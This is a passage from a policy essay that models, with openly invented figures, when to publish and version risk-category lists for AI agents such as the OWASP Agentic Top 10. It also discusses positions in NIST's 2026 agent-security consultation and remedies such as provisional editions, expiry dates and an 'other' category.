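If *b* = 10, *p* = 0.4, *s* = 5 and *m* = 30, the expected cost of mistakes is 0.4 × (5 + 30) = 14. This exceeds the benefit of 10, so waiting is better. If versioning, with permanent identifiers and frequent small releases, cuts *s* to 2 and *m* to 15, the expected cost falls to 0.4 × (2 + 15) = 6.8, and publishing now is better. The table shows the two effects separately.

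| Case | *s* | *m* | Expected cost at *p* = 0.4 | Publish now if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No versioning | 5 | 30 | 14 | 29% |
| Cheaper revision only | 2 | 30 | 12.8 | 31% |
| Less misdirected testing only | 5 | 15 | 8 | 50% |
| Both | 2 | 15 | 6.8 | 59% |

The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any agent list. With these figures, reducing misdirected testing is enough by itself to justify codifying early, but making revision easier is not. This matters when people complain about renumbering, because a wrong code in an article is easy to find, while nobody records the useful tests a team failed to write because it was working on something else.

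The model also leaves out lock-in, which happens when people keep using a wrong list after its publisher has corrected it. Suppose this happens with one wrong list in ten, at a further loss of 100. This adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4 to the expected cost with versioning, raising it from 6.8 to 10.8, so waiting is better again.

Tewari (2026), who works for an investment firm, adds another option, a pilot, in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which models how companies adopt AI. A company can deploy fully, wait, or run a pilot, which costs less than deployment and lets the company learn before it commits. A pilot is better than waiting when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Faster progress in AI can make immediate deployment less attractive, because a system installed today may benefit little from later improvements. Modular systems benefit more, which makes early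 commitment more attractive.

For a risk list, the equivalent of a pilot would be a provisional edition that nobody may write into a contract. Suppose its benefit is only 6, because fewer people use it, but *s* is 1 and *m* is 5. Its net value is 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the versioned list in the earlier example, −4 for the unversioned one, and 0 for waiting. A provisional edition can therefore be the best choice even if it is less useful while it lasts. Keeping it provisional would be difficult, since OWASP cannot stop a customer from copying a draft into a supplier questionnaire.

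### When waiting teaches little

The model's least realistic assumption is that waiting reveals the right categories. Editors learn from incidents, but they can compare incidents only if people already describe them using similar categories. If three companies report a "prompt attack", a "data leak" and an "AI error", an outsider cannot tell whether they all suffered the same failure.

Suppose that waiting reveals the right categories only with probability *q*. Otherwise, the editors publish the same list one period later, with the same chance of being wrong and the same costs. Waiting then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*p*(*s* + *m*), and publishing now is better when

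*b* > *qp*(*s* + *m*).

With the original figures and no versioning, the right-hand side is 14*q*, so publishing now is better if *q* is below about 71%. With versioning, publishing now is better for any *q*, because the right-hand side cannot exceed 6.8.

The formula favours early publication by assuming that users discover a wrong category within one period. They may not if every incident has to go into an existing category. Early categories can also bias the records. A company that looks only for listed failures will find more of them and miss others, and its data will seem to confirm the list.

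People can still learn while they wait to codify, because they can record facts before they agree on categories. When editors correct a category, they can re-sort old records with little effort by using classifiers like those OWASP used in 2026. But classifiers cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. If a report does not mention whether a person approved the agent's actions, no later scheme can reliably classify that incident by level of autonomy.

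Companies could agree on an incident form before they agree on a list of risk categories. The form could have separate fields for how the attack or error began, what the agent did, what it had permission to do and who was harmed. Choosing these fields also requires some theory of what matters, but adding a missing field is easier than splitting a category that has been in use for years.

### Positions in the 2026 NIST consultation

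By the March 2026 deadline, more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented on NIST's request for information about agent security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before the field had found the best techniques. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples that banks could adapt to their own risks.

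TechNet's concern about lock-in is reasonable. The card industry's standard, for example, named web application firewalls as an option for more than a decade. But TechNet was objecting to mandates, and NIST is not a regulator. Naming a risk leaves more freedom than prescribing a defence. BSA, a software trade group, gave NIST its own short list of four threats, including attackers poisoning the information an agent retains. Its comments show that an industry group can support early categories without supporting early mandates. Trade groups do have an interest in keeping guidance voluntary, since their members would bear the cost of complying.

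The technology-neutral guidance the banks requested would be less specific. A general instruction to control access would still apply if another protocol replaced MCP, but it would not include specific steps such as checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The practical examples the banks also asked for could supply such details. NIST could update these examples more easily than the main text, but someone would still have to keep them current.

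Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a startup that sells security for agents, made the opposite complaint in CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026). He thought NIST's work would probably arrive too late to address agents. He said NIST took about two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, and by then the industry had largely formed its own views. This is the late failure in Clark's theory, where the standard appears after companies have made their choices.

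Phipps is the only critic quoted in the article, and his company benefits if customers buy protection without waiting for NIST. He also exaggerated when he said that generative AI had been born and scaled up while NIST was writing the framework. NIST published the final version in January 2023, only two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI without replacing the framework. The original categories were broad enough to keep, but companies waited another 18 months for official advice on the technology they were adopting.

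NIST could publish provisional categories quickly and leave the choice of defences open. This could answer much of Phipps's complaint without creating the mandates TechNet fears. Preventing other organisations from treating the provisional categories as requirements would be harder.

### Remedies and what they give up

An expiry date can prevent an outdated list from staying in force. OWASP could announce that an edition lapses after 18 months unless the editors confirm or replace it. In ACM Queue's *Time and Place for Standards*, the computer designer Gordon Bell wrote that a standard has a limited life and should never undo consumers' investments. An expiry date can bring these two principles into conflict. If the editors are still arguing when an edition lapses, a contract that cites it may no longer require anything, although the risks remain. If they renew it automatically to avoid this,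 the date serves no purpose. OWASP could let the ranking expire but keep the identifiers permanently, so that old records would still make sense. Customers would still have to decide what to require between editions.

Another remedy is to make a category binding in stages, as the evidence for it grows. De Jong proposes something similar for ethics, with people examining the expectations and assumptions surrounding a technology while it is immature, and assessing its consequences in detail once they become clearer. An agent risk could start as a name used in reports. Testing for it could become recommended once researchers had demonstrated the risk on a realistic system, and required after a real incident. The evidence labels in MITRE's ATLAS could trigger these changes.

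A rule based on maturity would spare companies from mandatory tests for imaginary risks, but it would leave the first victims unprotected. If nobody has to guard against cascading failures until a serious one has occurred, the protocols between agents may be hard to change by then. De Jong accepts that a very large potential impact can justify attention to an unlikely scenario. The rule would therefore need an exception for severe or irreversible harm, and people would disagree about which risks qualified. The rule would also give companies a reason to hide incidents, since reporting one could create a new duty for them.

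TechNet prefers outcome-based requirements, which state a result and let each company decide how to achieve it. As an example, it says aviation regulators set outcomes according to risk instead of mandating uniform designs. But the US Federal Aviation Administration replaced many prescriptive design rules for small aeroplanes with performance-based ones only in 2017, and it relies on detailed industry standards to show manufacturers how they can comply. Aviation regulators also know roughly how many flights take place and investigate serious crashes, whereas nobody has comparable figures for agents.

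If a regulator required an agent to cause fewer than one serious incident per million tasks, companies would still need categories, because they would first have to agree on what counts as a task and as a serious incident. An agent could also meet the target for a year and fail the next day, when an attacker found a new method. Outcome-based requirements also lack the clear instructions that made the card industry's original rule useful to small shops.

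Versioning can also go beyond dated editions. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose AI standards made of separately versioned modules, so that editors can change one without disturbing the rest. This complicates compliance, because if a standard had ten modules and two versions of each were in use, suppliers could comply with 1,024 different combinations. A versioned standard can also still become mandatory. Wasi and colleagues use the software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a program's components, as a model. It became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and later procurement rules. They regard this as a good way to spread a standard, but a list of agent risks could become binding by the same route before its categories had settled.

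Adding an "other" category would take much less work. Suppose companies file 200 incidents under the Agentic Top 10, 30 of them under "other" with a short description of each. If 18 of those 30 involve instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen, the editors have good evidence that they need a new category. Without "other", most companies would probably file those 18 under Agent Goal Hijack, and the editors would see only a rise in goal hijacking.

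An "other" category makes a set of risk categories somewhat less precise. People in a hurry will use it for incidents that belong elsewhere, and nobody can write a standard test for it. Someone also has to read the descriptions of the incidents filed there. A volunteer could read 30 in an afternoon, but 3,000 would need software to group them first and people to check the groups.
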